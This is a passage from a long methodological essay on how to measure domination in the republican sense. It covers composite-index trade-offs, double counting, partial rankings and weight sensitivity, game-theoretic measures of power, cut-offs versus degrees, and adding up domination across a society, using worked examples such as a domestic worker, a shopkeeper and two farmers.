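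The best-known criticism of the new index concerns the tradeoffs it implies between income and its other dimensions. *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion 2011) calculated how much extra income per person would keep a country's score unchanged if life expectancy fell by a year. The amount was $0.51 a year in Zimbabwe and about $9,000 in the richest countries. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's annual income per person by 52 cents and shortened lives by a year would therefore have improved its score. The implied value of a year of life was over 17,000 times higher in the richest country than in the poorest, though income was only 460 times higher. *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion 2012) added that the index valued extra schooling at many times its economic return.

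An assessor can do the same calculation for domination. Suppose each dependency score is the person's exit cost divided by his savings plus a year's pay, and that this total is $50,000 for both the unionised worker and the shopkeeper. If the worker's arbitrariness rose from 0.2 to 0.3, his exit cost would have to fall from $45,000 to $30,000 to keep his product the same. If the shopkeeper's rose from 0.9 to 1, his exit cost would have to fall from $20,000 to $18,000. So under the product, a 0.1 rise in arbitrariness is equivalent to $15,000 of exit cost for the worker and $2,000 for the shopkeeper.

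Some of this gap makes sense, because limits on power matter more to someone who can't easily leave. But more of it arises because a product depends on proportional changes, and going from 0.2 to 0.3 is a 50% increase while going from 0.9 to 1 is an increase of about 11%. An assessor who can't defend the two trade-offs should change the rule or the scale, or derive the score from a model of what each party could do to the other.

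Critics also complained that the new index made Africa look worse. One of its makers replied in NYU DRI's *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* (2010) that people should judge a method by its principles, not by whether they like its conclusions. NYU DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), the critics' response, held the data fixed and found that the new formula alone caused a sizeable drop for low-scoring countries, many of them in sub-Saharan Africa. Both sides could be right, since the size of the drop doesn't settle whether the formula is good.

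Ravallion proposed an alternative to the HDI with different trade-offs. *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* found that the alternative had more sensible trade-offs but the HDI produced more sensible rankings. So an assessor should check both the trade-offs a formula implies and the rankings it produces, because a formula can do well on one and badly on the other.

### Counting the same thing twice

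If two indicators measure the same thing, the OECD handbook points out, its real weight is the sum of their weights. This is where the objection that imbalance overlaps with dependency affects the total. Write D for the subject's dependence, P for the power-holder's and A for arbitrariness. Emerson's power advantage is D − P, so the average becomes:

(D + A + (D − P)) / 3 = (2D + A − P) / 3

If imbalance is measured as the subject's dependency minus the power-holder's, adding the three scores with equal weights counts the subject's dependency twice. Dependency then has twice the weight of arbitrariness, though the assessor meant to weight them equally. Multiplying the scores nearly squares the subject's dependency when the power-holder hardly needs the subject.

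The subscriber's imbalance of 0.5 probably repeats her dependency, because her leaving would make no noticeable difference to the service. The shopkeeper's imbalance is higher than his dependency, and does not repeat it, because the gang could do worse to him than make him move, such as burning down the shop. Repeating dependency in the imbalance score helps to explain why the shopkeeper and the unionised worker tie. Without imbalance, their averages are 0.65 and 0.55.

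Imbalance can overlap with arbitrariness in the same way, if the assessor has already counted the subject's power to retaliate as a constraint.

Two scores can be correlated without double counting. The handbook mentions an index of business readiness in which the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88 but might still measure different things. Likewise, migrants on tied visas may face both high exit costs and weak legal protection, which are separate disadvantages. To find double counting, the assessor has to check which facts went into each score. If a dismissed worker's lost wages appear under both dependency and imbalance, the assessor should remove them from one.

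### Ranking without a formula

An assessor can also rank cases without combining the components. A partial ranking places one case above another only if it scores at least as high on every component and higher on at least one. By this test, the domestic worker is more dominated than the unionised worker and the subscriber. She is not ranked against the shopkeeper, because the gang's power is slightly more arbitrary than her employer's. The other three are not ranked against each other, so the method ranks only two of the six pairs. But it needs only ordinal scores, so relabelling them in a way that preserves their order cannot change either result.

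Another method compares cases in pairs by majority vote among the components. In the OECD handbook's version, one case beats another if it scores higher on more of the indicators. The unionised worker beats both the shopkeeper and the subscriber on dependency and imbalance. The shopkeeper beats the subscriber on arbitrariness and imbalance. The domestic worker beats all three, so the order is domestic worker, unionised worker, shopkeeper, subscriber.

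This puts the unionised worker alone in second place, which the other two held under the product and the minimum. The method ignores how far apart the scores are, so the worker's 0.2 for arbitrariness against the shopkeeper's 0.9 counts no more than a narrow defeat would. If imbalance largely repeats dependency, dependency also gets two of the three votes. The results can also be circular, as they were for the housing office, the warden and the residents' meeting.

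Alkire and Foster's counting method for poverty also works with ordinal data. They set a cut-off for each dimension, count how many dimensions a person falls short in, and call the person poor if the count reaches a chosen minimum. Requiring a shortfall in every dimension would miss people who face extensive hardship but are, say, healthy, while requiring only one would often classify most of the population as poor.

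For domination, the count would be the number of components on which a case reaches the cut-off. With cut-offs of 0.6, the domestic worker has a count of 3, the unionised worker and the shopkeeper 2 each, and the subscriber 0. With cut-offs of 0.5, the subscriber's count is 3, the same as the domestic worker's. Relabelling the scores and cut-offs together would not change the counts, but they depend heavily on where the cut-offs are set.

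### Testing a ranking by changing the weights

Giving dependency, arbitrariness and imbalance equal weights is a choice that also needs to be justified. Alkire and Foster quote James Foster and Amartya Sen as saying that weights should "remain open to criticism and chastisement". A simple way to open the weights to criticism is to recalculate the ranking for every reasonable set of weights.

Suppose the assessor thinks each component deserves at least a fifth of the total weight. In steps of 0.1, 15 sets of weights meet this condition, from 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 to 0.2, 0.2, 0.6. For the average, the assessor multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. For the geometric mean, the assessor raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. The table shows how often each comparison holds.

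| | Weighted average | Weighted geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic worker above all the others | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Shopkeeper above subscriber | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Unionised worker above subscriber | 14 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Unionised worker above shopkeeper | 8 of 15 | 6 of 15 |

The domestic worker ranks first under most weightings. The shopkeeper could overtake her on a weighted average only if arbitrariness had more than three quarters of the weight. The unionised worker and the shopkeeper are about equally likely to rank second, and their order depends mostly on the weights the assessor chooses.

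The test also allows a compromise between a full ranking and a partial one. People who can't agree on exact weights may still agree that each component should get at least a fifth of the total. The assessor can then publish only the comparisons that hold for all such weights, which settles four of the six pairs instead of two. The shopkeeper still ranks above the subscriber only if scoring by the minimum is ruled out, because that would reverse their order.

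Weights are only one source of uncertainty. The OECD handbook also suggests varying the choice of indicators, the error in the data, the treatment of missing values, the normalisation and the aggregation rule. A small error in one score can matter as much as a change of weights. If the unionised worker's arbitrariness were 0.3 instead of 0.2, his product would equal the shopkeeper's, 0.216.

Tests like this can also strengthen a result. Alkire and Foster compared poverty among Hispanic, Black and white adults in the United States, using income, health, health insurance and schooling. Measured poverty was highest among Hispanic adults and lowest among white adults whether they set the minimum number of deprivations for counting someone as poor at one, two, three or four.

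### What to publish with the score

The assessor should report the three component scores before any total. Each score should have a range that reflects doubts about the evidence and a note on whether its scale is ordinal, interval or ratio. If the arbitrariness score is only ordinal, the assessor should publish the partial ranking and leave out the product of the three scores.

If the scales do support a total, the assessor should state the rule for combining the scores, explain for each component whether a zero makes the total zero and why, and give a few of the implied trade-offs in money, as Ravallion did for the HDI. The assessor should also list what went into the imbalance score, so that readers can see whether exit costs are counted twice.

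Each case should have a range of ranks as well as a score. Under both weighted rules, with each of the 15 sets of weights, and under the minimum, the domestic worker always ranks first, the shopkeeper second or third, and the unionised worker and the subscriber can each rank anywhere from second place to last place.

The components also show what might help. The unionised worker and the shopkeeper both average 0.63, but a grant for moving house would do more for the worker, and better policing would do more for the shopkeeper. A ministry could not tell this from the averages alone.

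## Deriving a score from what each party could do to the other

An assessor can model the relationship as a game instead of scoring dependency, arbitrariness and imbalance separately and then having to find a way to combine the scores. The assessor lists what each party could do, estimates what each outcome would be worth to both parties, and calculates one score from the resulting model. Lost wages or legal penalties are harder to count twice because they enter the model once, as part of what an outcome is worth.

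This approach suits Lovett's definition of a social relationship, in which each party's best move depends on the other's. His 2010 book uses formal modelling alongside conceptual analysis and social theory. The measures below come from other writers, and several measure freedom rather than domination.

### The chance of getting permission

Ian Carter measures a person's overall freedom by combining the probabilities that nobody will stop them from doing each thing they might do. He takes those probabilities as given. In *Freedom, Power, and Success*, Braham (2004) derives them from the rules about whose agreement the person needs.

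Suppose Nadia, the laboratory technician, wants a month of unpaid leave and needs at least two of three managers to approve it. If all three refuse, she can't go. But no single manager is stopping her, since she would still be one approval short if any one of them gave in. Carter's definition, on which someone is unfree only if some other agent prevents them, therefore misses her case. Braham avoids this by letting a set of people do the preventing. His measure is a conditional probability:

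freedom to take leave = probability that Nadia gets leave, given that she asks for it

If each manager is equally likely to say yes or no, there are eight equally likely combinations of answers. Four of them contain at least two approvals, so Nadia's freedom is 0.5. It would also be 0.5 if one director decided alone, but 0.125 if all three managers had to agree. Braham accepts that a few people with vetoes restrict her more than a single boss does, since one person's consent is easier to get than everyone's. He also accepts that the measure gives a majority vote and a dictator the same score, which he attributes to Berlin's idea of liberty rather than to his way of measuring it.

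Republicans will object that a slave whose master nearly always says yes would score close to 1. Braham replies that freedom from domination is the special case in which no set of people could stop you, whatever they wanted. That is correct, but this test only separates people whom nobody could stop from everyone else, so it can't rank a slave against Nadia. To measure degrees, an assessor could give every power-holder even odds of consenting, so that a master's kindness made no difference. The score would then reflect whose consent the subject needs, but not how much a refusal would harm her or how easily she could leave.

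### How far the world would have to change

Cote (2021), in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value*, proposes a measure based on how much the world would have to change before someone lost an option they now have. The measure requires a way to calculate the distance between two possible worlds.

A simple version would count the steps it takes for someone to lose an option. A slave whose master lets him visit the town loses that option as soon as the master changes his mind, which is one step. The miner with the union agreement loses his job only if the company wants him gone, one of the listed grounds applies and the hearing goes against him, which is three steps.

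The count depends on how finely the assessor divides the steps. If a three-person panel runs the hearing and two votes decide it, the miner could be four steps from dismissal. The steps also differ in size, since a kind master would have to change more than a brutal one to become cruel. If the assessor allowed for that, the kind master's slave would score as freer, which republicans deny he is. To avoid this, the assessor can treat every change in the power-holder's wishes as equally small and count only the obstacles left once the power-holder wants to interfere, which comes close to scoring the constraints on power directly.

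Cote argues that economists who disagree about how to measure inflation agree on what it is, whereas people who disagree about how to measure freedom usually disagree about what freedom is. Disagreement about which changes to count is also disagreement about what freedom is, so better data will not resolve it.

### Loss to one side, cost to the other

A set of unpublished draft notes measures domination directly. The notes start from an equilibrium, like those in the bakery game, and consider what each party could do to the other by departing from it alone. The basic formula, as it appears in *Domination Measure*, is:

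capacity to dominate = loss to the other party / cost to oneself

If a party has several ways to depart, *Two-Player Model* uses the one with the highest ratio. The notes call the loss "interference" and the cost "arbitrariness". The second label is confusing because a high cost restrains a power-holder, which makes their power less arbitrary in the republican sense.

In the notes' main example, two farmers each choose between corn and tomatoes. The first number in each cell is the row farmer's payoff and the second is the column farmer's.

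| | Column farmer grows corn | Column farmer grows tomatoes |
|---|---|---|
| Row farmer grows corn | 2, 4 | 4, 3 |
| Row farmer grows tomatoes | 5, 5 | 3, 2 |

In equilibrium, the row farmer grows tomatoes, the column farmer grows corn, and both get 5. If the row farmer switched to corn, he would lose 3 and the other farmer would lose 1, so his capacity is 1/3. If the column farmer switched to tomatoes, she would lose 3 and the other farmer would lose 2, so her capacity is 2/3.

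The formula counts power that nobody uses, as republicans think a measure of domination should. *Axioms and Theorems of Republican Liberty* gives an example in which one player can either do nothing, which leaves both players with 0, or intervene, which lowers her payoff by 1 and the other player's by 5. In equilibrium she does nothing, but her score is 5. Her score doubles if intervening would lower the other player's payoff by 10, though she still does nothing.

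But payoffs represent how much each party values an outcome, and the two parties' payoffs have no common unit. Multiplying all the column farmer's payoffs by ten does not change her preferences, yet it raises the row farmer's score to 10/3 and lowers hers to 1/15, which reverses their order.

The notes' proposed solution is to divide each loss and each cost by a range of payoffs. *Normalizing the Capacity to Dominate* uses the range over the whole table, which leaves the farmers' scores at 1/3 and 2/3. But a separate draft, also titled *Domination Measure*, calculates that if the row farmer's payoff when he grows corn and she grows tomatoes rose from 4 to 400, his score would rise from 1/3 to about 44. This would happen even though neither farmer can reach that outcome from the equilibrium by acting alone.

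*Two-Player Model* uses only the outcomes that a party can reach by changing their own choice. If each party has just two options, the loss and the cost always equal the whole range, so the score can only be 1, if departing hurts the other party, or −1, if it helps them. Both farmers get 1, and so do the player who could make the other lose 5 and the player who could make the other lose 10. Solving the problem of units therefore removes the formula's main attraction.

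*Two-Player Model* also states a theorem that the difference between the two parties' capacities is the only measure that satisfies four axioms. The third axiom is blank and the proof is unfinished. The theorem is also false as it stands, because the measure violates the fourth axiom, which requires equal capacities whenever the largest losses that the parties can inflict on each other are equal. Suppose X has one way to hurt Y, which makes Y lose 2. Y can make X lose 2 by losing 4 itself, or make X lose 1 by losing 1. The largest loss is 2 on both sides, but after normalisation X's capacity is 1, while Y's second option gives it 0.5/0.25 = 2.

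### When the robbery is the equilibrium

*Two-Player Model* treats the equilibrium as the "non-arbitrary" outcome and measures losses against it. This is a mistake because the equilibrium can itself be a robbery, as a game in *A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025) shows. Sona bought a car for $500 and offers it to Ravi for $600. It is worth $900 to him, so a sale would gain him $300 and her $100. Then Ravi gets a gun and can demand the car for nothing. If Sona hands it over, he gains $900 and she loses $500. If she refuses, he gets nothing and she loses $1,000. In the new equilibrium, he threatens her and she gives him the car.

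If Sona refused, Ravi would lose $900 and she would lose $500, so her capacity to dominate is 1.8. If Ravi put the gun away and bought the car, he would lose $600 and Sona would gain $600, for a score of −1. If he walked away, he would score about −0.56. His capacity is the higher of his two scores, −0.56, so Sona, the victim, counts as the more powerful party under the formula.

A stable system of slavery would have the same effect. A master who freed a slave would depart from the equilibrium, making himself worse off and the slave better off, which gives him a negative score. Only cruelty beyond what was normal would count towards domination.

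*A Model for the Capability Approach* adds that the law can restore the original sale by making the threat worth less than $300 to Ravi. Suppose he expects a punishment equivalent to $700, so that threatening Sona is worth only $200 and the sale becomes the equilibrium. Compared with the sale, a threat would cost Sona $600 and Ravi $100, so his score is 6. The law protects Sona, but it raises Ravi's score from −0.56 to 6. A punishment of $2,100 would lower his score to 0.4, so once the equilibrium is peaceful, heavier penalties do reduce the score, as they should.

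The assessor could instead use the voluntary sale as the baseline in every case. Before the law existed, though, a threat cost Sona $600 and earned Ravi an extra $600, which still gives a ratio of −1. A ratio cannot handle interference that pays. It is better to report the two figures side by side:

| | Loss to Sona from a threat | Cost to Ravi |
|---|---|---|
| No law | $600 | −$600 |
| Punishment worth $700 | $600 | $100 |
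| Punishment worth $2,100 | $600 | $1,500 |

Sona has the same amount to lose throughout, but Ravi has less and less reason to threaten her.

### Varying what the power-holder wants

Other measures leave the power-holder free to choose and estimate how the outcome would change if they wanted something else. *A General Measure of Bargaining Power for Non-cooperative Games* (Görlach and Motz, 2024) assesses a player's influence by how much changes in that player's preferences affect outcomes. According to *Power and freedom in mechanisms* (Basteck and Lojkine, 2025), this measure considers only the other players' preferences as alternatives. That is a problem for measuring domination because if a master happened to want exactly what his slave wanted, swapping in the slave's preferences would change nothing, and the master would seem to have no influence.

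*A mathematical theory of power* (2024) measures power by varying how much one party cares about the other. In one of its games, God chooses between two options and Man has no choice. If God is indifferent to Man, Man's payoff averages 0. If God cares about Man at all, Man's payoff is 100. God therefore has total potential power over Man, and Man has none over God. A similar test for the armed Ravi would compare Sona's $100 gain if he is considerate with her $500 loss if he is ruthless. The difference is $600, whether he is actually considerate or ruthless.

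Basteck and Lojkine's own measure uses menus of outcomes and does not need payoffs. A person's menu is the set of outcomes she could bring about by stating different preferences while everyone else's stayed the same. Her menu of outcomes for herself measures her freedom, and her menu of outcomes for other people measures her power over them.

Suppose three tenants take turns choosing among three flats, first Ivo, then Mei, then Paul. Ivo can take any flat, Mei can take either of the two left, and Paul gets the last one. Mei likes flat 1 best and flat 3 least. If Ivo takes flat 1 or flat 2, Paul ends up in flat 3, but if Ivo takes flat 3, Paul ends up in flat 2. Ivo therefore has some power over where Paul lives, even if he never thinks about Paul. Paul has no power over either of the others.

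Basteck and Lojkine find a trade-off between two kinds of efficient rule. When people choose in a fixed order, they have no more influence over one another than efficiency requires, but the order settles in advance who has the most freedom. Rules that let people trade what they start with give everyone a completely free choice in at least some circumstances, but can also give one person the greatest possible power over another.

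Counting outcomes gives a slightly smaller flat as much weight as eviction. The method also covers only rules under which honesty is always each person's best strategy, so it leaves out most bargaining and threats.

### Listing the options and pricing them

Apart from Basteck and Lojkine's, the game-based measures of power need both a full list of what each party could do and a value for every outcome. The ratio is particularly sensitive to the list. Suppose the assessor starts with dismissal, which would cost Nadia $8,400 and the hospital $6,000, and then thinks of two lesser things that the hospital could do to her:

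| What the hospital could do | Loss to Nadia | Cost to the hospital | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss her | $8,400 | $6,000 | 1.4 |
| Give her only night shifts for a year | $1,500 | $500 | 3 |
| Refuse her a reference | $2,000 | $0 | Infinite |

If dismissal is the only option, the ratio is Nadia's dependence divided by the hospital's, which restates Emerson's comparison. Adding the other two options raises the hospital's capacity from 1.4 to infinity, though nothing about the job has changed. Even a trivial act has this effect if the party doing it loses nothing by it, so a flatmate who could eat someone's biscuits on those terms would also score infinity.

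Braham concedes that calculating someone's freedom is unrealistic except where the rules of the game are clear, and suggests bureaucracies as an example. In a permit office, the regulations may state who has to approve an application and on what grounds they can refuse. For an employer, the assessor could list possible actions using tribunal cases and grievance records, which show what managers in similar positions have done. The list would still miss threats so effective that nobody complained.

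The power-holder's losses are usually harder to estimate than the subject's. The assessor can estimate Nadia's losses from wages, rents and job adverts, but what the hospital would lose by treating her badly depends on how many other technicians would quit and how much its managers would mind. The hospital may not know this itself, and if it does, it has a reason to exaggerate its losses. An assessor without good figures for the hospital's losses can still publish the list of acts with a range for each loss, and note which acts a law, a contract or another employee could stop.

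## Whether to report a degree or a pass-or-fail status

Someone will ask what a severity score of 0.52 means, whichever method produced it. A judge or minister may only want to know whether a worker is dominated. Philosophers disagree about whether that question has a yes-or-no answer, and the best way to report the results depends on who is right.

### Degrees and standing

Reporting degrees makes it possible to record differences that nearly everyone accepts. Slavery, for example, is worse than a job with a capricious boss, though both involve unchecked power. Reforms can also help people without freeing them. Suppose the domestic worker on a tied visa wins the right to keep her passport. She can now go out without asking for it, but she would still have to leave the country if she quit. A pass-or-fail measure would record no change. Pettit wrote in 2026 that, on the modern republican view,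 any degree of domination reduces a person's freedom to some extent.

The republican tradition also supports reporting a pass-or-fail status. The Romans contrasted the free person with the slave, and republicans still think of freedom as a secure standing among other people, which someone either has or lacks. Pass-or-fail results are also easier to act on, because an inspector must decide whether or not to intervene in a household.

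Pettit combines the two views. He thinks that domination in any choice may be bad to some extent, but that it is clearly objectionable only when it threatens a person's basic liberties. These are the choices people need to flourish in their society, such as where to live, whom to associate with and which contracts to sign. A free person has adequate security in these choices, meaning that nobody's power over her gives her good reason for fear or deference. She doesn't need complete protection, since trivial penalties don't matter and the prospect of being shunned may be enough to restrain a richer neighbour. Similarly, doctors measure blood pressure on a scale and diagnose hypertension above a certain level.

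Pettit also requires this security to be equal, and quotes Cicero's remark that liberty "isn't liberty at all" unless it is equal throughout. A fixed cut-off can't show whether people are equally secure. If the cut-off were 0.5 and most men in a country scored 0.1 while most women scored 0.4, everyone would pass, though women would be much less secure. An assessor who reports a status therefore also has to compare groups.

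### Power or rank

Dorothea Gädeke argues in *Does a Mugger Dominate?* that looking only at two people's powers is the wrong way to identify domination. She imagines a mugger pointing a gun at someone in a park, which Pettit counts as domination. If the ability to shoot is enough, the mugger also dominates a sunbather who has never noticed him. If he dominates only the person he is threatening, domination seems to be the same as interference. Pettit responds by limiting domination through the ability to shoot to people the mugger has noticed, but Gädeke doesn't think this solves the problem.

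Gädeke's solution is that the mugger dominates only if laws or social norms support his power. In a society that tolerates attacks on women, he dominates the women he has noticed but not the men, though he could shoot any of them. In a society of equals he dominates nobody, because his power depends on finding someone alone and would disappear as soon as help arrived. She adds that if an analysis ignores whether laws or norms support the mugger, a white man mugging a Black woman in a racist and sexist society will look the same as a Black woman mugging a white man.

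A score based on what two people could do to each other during the robbery would have this fault. The assessor can partly correct it by recalculating the score for other circumstances, such as when a passer-by turns up, the victim calls the police or the case goes to court. In Gädeke's sexist society, a male victim's score would fall each time, while a female victim's would hardly change.

This correction does not help with what Gädeke calls systemic domination. She describes a woman who lives and works only with other women but still faces norms about her sexuality that she had no part in making. No particular man has power over her, so every two-party score would be close to zero, yet Gädeke counts her as dominated. Hasan (2021), in *Republicanism and Structural Domination*, goes further and argues that the institution of slavery dominates the slave and that labour law dominates the worker.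 According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a mob boss who demands protection money doesn't dominate anyone, because the boss's power has no social authority behind it.

This matters for the shopkeeper who pays protection money to a gang. His scores for dependency, arbitrariness and imbalance averaged 0.63, but Hasan's view implies that he should score zero. On Gädeke's view, the score depends on why nobody restrains the gang. If the police neglect the district because of its residents' race, the gang's power may well be domination. It would be odd to conclude from the gang's lack of social approval that it doesn't dominate the shopkeeper. The assessor can score the gang as before and note in a separate column whether law or custom supports its power, so that readers who agree with Hasan can leave the case out.

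Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, instead thinks that worries about domination mix up two complaints, one about being exposed to invasion and the other about ranking below others in a social hierarchy. In his view, Gädeke has isolated the second complaint, so her account is about inferiority rather than domination. He imagines a society where drivers often pick up white hitchhikers but never Black ones. Declining to give someone a lift doesn't interfere with their choices, but the Black hitchhikers still have a lower status. In another of his examples, the law announces harsher punishments for assaulting white people than for assaulting Black people, though both punishments deter equally well. A score for one party's power over another would miss the wrong in both cases.

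In reply to Kolodny's earlier book, Pettit's 2026 paper argues that domination and subordination are separate complaints that happen to share their main examples. For Pettit, a slave's main grievance is being vulnerable to the master, and low rank follows once everyone knows about the master's power. He also points out that, on Kolodny's account, subordination exists only if the stronger party uses or endorses his power, or the weaker party submits to it. In Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, Torvald has legal power over his wife, Nora. If subordination were the only problem, it would be solved once Torvald had nothing but goodwill towards her, even if the law stayed the same. The weaker party could also end her subordination by being defiant, and might be to blame for it if she wasn't.

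Pettit's reply is convincing as an argument about measurement, because a subordination score would fall when a master became kinder and a domination score should not. But the hitchhikers have a real complaint, so an assessor should report differences in rank separately.

Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, argues that the two sides are closer than Kolodny thinks, and that republicans could borrow his list of "tempering factors", which make a hierarchy less objectionable. A hierarchy is tempered if it is brief, applies only in one setting, limits what the superior can demand or is easy to escape. Most of these factors are already part of a domination score. The exit cost reflects how easy the hierarchy is to escape, the arbitrariness score reflects limits on what the superior can demand, and the period and choices being scored reflect how long it lasts and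 where it applies.

### Cheap domination

If a measure counts every unchecked power as domination, it implies that everyone dominates everyone else. Anyone can take the last seat in a café before someone else does, a strong neighbour could knock down a weaker one, and a stranger could slash a car's tyres at night. The word "domination" then no longer identifies a serious wrong, which philosophers call the problem of cheap domination.

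Marilyn Friedman counts only actual or attempted interference as domination, which would mean that a kind master does not dominate. Christopher McCammon counts only power that lets one person impose their will on another by making refusal worse than compliance, even if complying is almost unbearable. A gang may have such power, but someone eyeing the last seat in a café does not. Gädeke argues that domination depends on whether an interaction expresses unequal standing, not on how important the interaction is. On her view, losing a café seat to a faster customer is trivial, but losing it to a rule that reserves seats for white customers is not.

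An assessor can also disregard any score below a cut-off. Ingham and Lovett's test of whether people can safely ignore a power-holder includes such a cut-off. A numerical cut-off is cruder, but it doesn't require a theory of which powers are serious. The assessor should apply it to the whole relationship and not to each choice, because powers that fall below the cut-off separately may exceed it together. For example, a live-in employer might control a worker's meals, clothes, phone calls and visitors. Bryan's *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* (2021) makes a similar point, that people who are subject to arbitrary power in trivial choices are often subject to it in important ones too.

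### How remote a threat can be

A cut-off on severity excludes small powers but not serious ones that are unlikely to be used. Bryan discusses Gerald Gaus's example of a former Soviet general who kept some nuclear missiles in working order during the 1990s as a hobby. Gaus finds it absurd to say that Gaus's own freedom increased when the general gave them up. But the general would score close to the maximum on dependency, arbitrariness and power imbalance, because few people could afford to move out of range, nothing constrained him, and people within range could do nothing to him in return.

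Lovett's 2010 account avoids this result because the general has no social relationship with the people in range. Bryan rejects this answer because people who learned about the general would have good reason to start worrying about his moods. He accepts that the general dominates them. He also accepts Paul Sagar's claim, meant as an objection, that on the republican view OPEC makes people around the world less free because it could raise oil prices sharply.

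Reporting degrees makes the OPEC case easier to accept. If a price rise would cost a household 2% of its resources, the household might score 0.02 or so, which sounds less strange than saying OPEC has made the household unfree. Reporting degrees doesn't help with the general, because what he could do is so terrible.

Bryan counts a threat only if the interference would be intentional, would affect people's standing as citizens, and is possible without a change in human psychology or a sudden revolution. He doesn't say exactly where the last limit lies. Pettit's 2026 paper offers a more usable distinction. Someone who could interfere now just by deciding to already dominates, however unlikely they are to do it. If they would first have to acquire the means, domination is only a possibility, and people should worry about it in proportion to how likely it is. On this test the general dominates,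 but an officer who would have to break into a guarded silo does not.

An assessor can list the obstacles to an act other than the power-holder's own wishes, and estimate the chance that all of them will be gone at some point in the period. Cases below a stated probability, say 1%, could then be left out. The estimate should use evidence about the people concerned, because a city's overall crime rate would understate the danger to a group that attackers single out. *Being Free, Feeling Free*, an article on race, gender and republican domination, defends the judgement of members of oppressed groups who fear attack, on the basis of the evidence they have.

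It also makes sense to report distant threats separately. Bryan treats them mainly as a test of institutions, since the general's missiles would show that weapons controls were lax. Adding a high score to everyone in range would hide the differences between those people. Bryan admits that guarding against every such threat would require global rules that could leave citizens with less to decide for themselves.

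### Three designs compared

Suppose a ministry scores 1,000 domestic workers from 0 to 1 and sets the cut-off at 0.5. The 400 who live in their own homes score 0.48. Another 400 live with their employers and score 0.52. The remaining 200 have visas tied to one employer and score 0.90.

The ministry can afford one of three reforms. A job-matching service would lower the live-out workers' score to 0.28, a slightly longer notice period would lower the live-in workers' to 0.49, and letting visa holders change employers would lower theirs to 0.60. The table shows the results under a pure scale, a pure cut-off, and a cut-off with severity measured above it. The last design scores each worker above 0.5 by how far they exceed it, scores everyone else zero, and averages over all 1,000 workers.

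| | Average score | Share above 0.5 | Average excess over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reform | 0.580 | 60% | 0.088 |
| Job-matching service | 0.500 | 60% | 0.088 |
| Longer notice period | 0.568 | 20% | 0.080 |
| Visa holders can change employers | 0.520 | 60% | 0.028 |

The pure scale favours the job-matching service, the pure cut-off favours the longer notice period, and the excess favours the visa reform.

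A government could manipulate the average by offsetting a serious harm to a few people with small gains for many. For example, if the visa holders' score rose to 1 while the live-out workers' score fell by 0.06, the average would still fall. Expanding the population to include 1,000 office workers who each score 0.1 would also cut the average, to 0.34, without helping anyone.

The pure cut-off is the easiest to game. The notice period changes 400 people's scores by only 0.03, yet it cuts the reported number of dominated workers by two thirds. Employers could write contracts that score 0.49. The visa holders' score could also rise to 1 without changing that number.

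Reporting the excess discourages most of these tricks, but adding the office workers would still halve it, from 0.088 to 0.044. The excess also doesn't measure changes below the cut-off, so the live-out workers could go from 0.28 to 0.48 without affecting it. A government could also raise the cut-off to 0.55, which would lower the excess from 0.088 to 0.070 and the share of dominated workers from 60% to 20%. To prevent this, the ministry should fix both the cut-off and the group of workers covered before anyone collects data, and keep reporting results on the old basis if either changes later.

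Scoring errors also matter less for the excess than for the share. If the live-in workers' true score were 0.49, the excess would be 0.080 instead of 0.088, but the share would be 20% instead of 60%. But the share only needs scores that rank people correctly, while the average and the excess need equal differences in score to represent equal differences in domination.

Of the three, the excess fits Pettit's view best, because it treats a secure standing as a threshold and still distinguishes a bad job from near-slavery. But it gives the live-out workers a zero, although Pettit thinks any degree of domination reduces freedom. The ministry should therefore publish the distribution of scores alongside the excess. An inspector who needs a yes-or-no answer about one household could treat scores between 0.45 and 0.55 as a reason to investigate further.

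### Placing the cut-off

Cases that people agree on can narrow the range of possible cut-offs. Slavery falls above any reasonable cut-off and the race for a café seat falls below it, but most jobs, tenancies and marriages lie between the two.

Evidence about behaviour can narrow the range further. If adequate security means having no good reason for fear or deference, an assessor can compare how often workers with different scores report unpaid wages, refuse dangerous tasks or take the sick leave they are entitled to. If, for example, 60% of those scoring around 0.4 reported unpaid wages but only 20% of those scoring around 0.5 did, a cut-off between 0.4 and 0.5 would have some support. If the share fell steadily as scores rose, the data wouldn't support any particular cut-off.

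As Pettit explains, individual behaviour is a poor guide to domination. Timid people may be afraid of someone who has no power over them, brave people may defy someone who does, and some people defer because they want to be liked. Comparing large groups reduces the first two problems. Interviewers can help with the third by asking people what they think would happen if they refused to defer.

How much fear is acceptable is a moral question, and so is which choices count as basic liberties. Pettit thinks the list of basic liberties varies with technology and culture. An assessor can therefore study what people need to live well in a particular society, but still has to judge which of those needs are basic.

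The right cut-off also depends on which mistake would be worse. Offering free legal advice to someone who doesn't need it does little harm, while prosecuting an employer on a doubtful score could do a lot. A ministry could reasonably offer advice to workers who score above 0.4 and prosecute only in cases above 0.7.

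## Adding up domination across a whole society

Lovett's principle of justice, as BIEN quotes it, is to minimise the expected sum total of domination among a society's present and future members, counting each member's domination equally. Anyone applying it must decide what "expected" covers, who the members are, and whether simple addition is the right way to combine their domination.

### What goes into the sum

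"Expected" makes more sense as uncertainty about which powers people will be under. It cannot refer to how much mistreatment is likely, since people are dominated even by power that goes unused. Suppose one constitution would keep a country's total domination at 300 for certain. A second would reduce it to 100 but has a one in ten chance of ending in a coup, which would raise it to 2,500. The second constitution's expected total is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 2,500 = 340, so the principle favours the first. An assessor who scored only the laws in force under each constitution, ignoring the risk of a coup, would choose the second.

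Counting only "members" of a society could leave out the people with the worst scores, such as the domestic worker on a tied visa, if temporary migrants don't qualify as members. If they do qualify, a government could lower the total by deporting her. The assessor can avoid both problems by counting everyone whom the country's institutions expose to power or could protect from it, and by continuing to count them if they are sent away.

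If the total includes future members, it keeps growing the further ahead one looks, so the assessor needs to compare policies up to the same end date. A reform that removes 50 points a year but lapses after five years removes 250 in total. One that removes 15 points a year for thirty years removes 450, but it would rank lower in a five-year study, which would count only 75 of those points.

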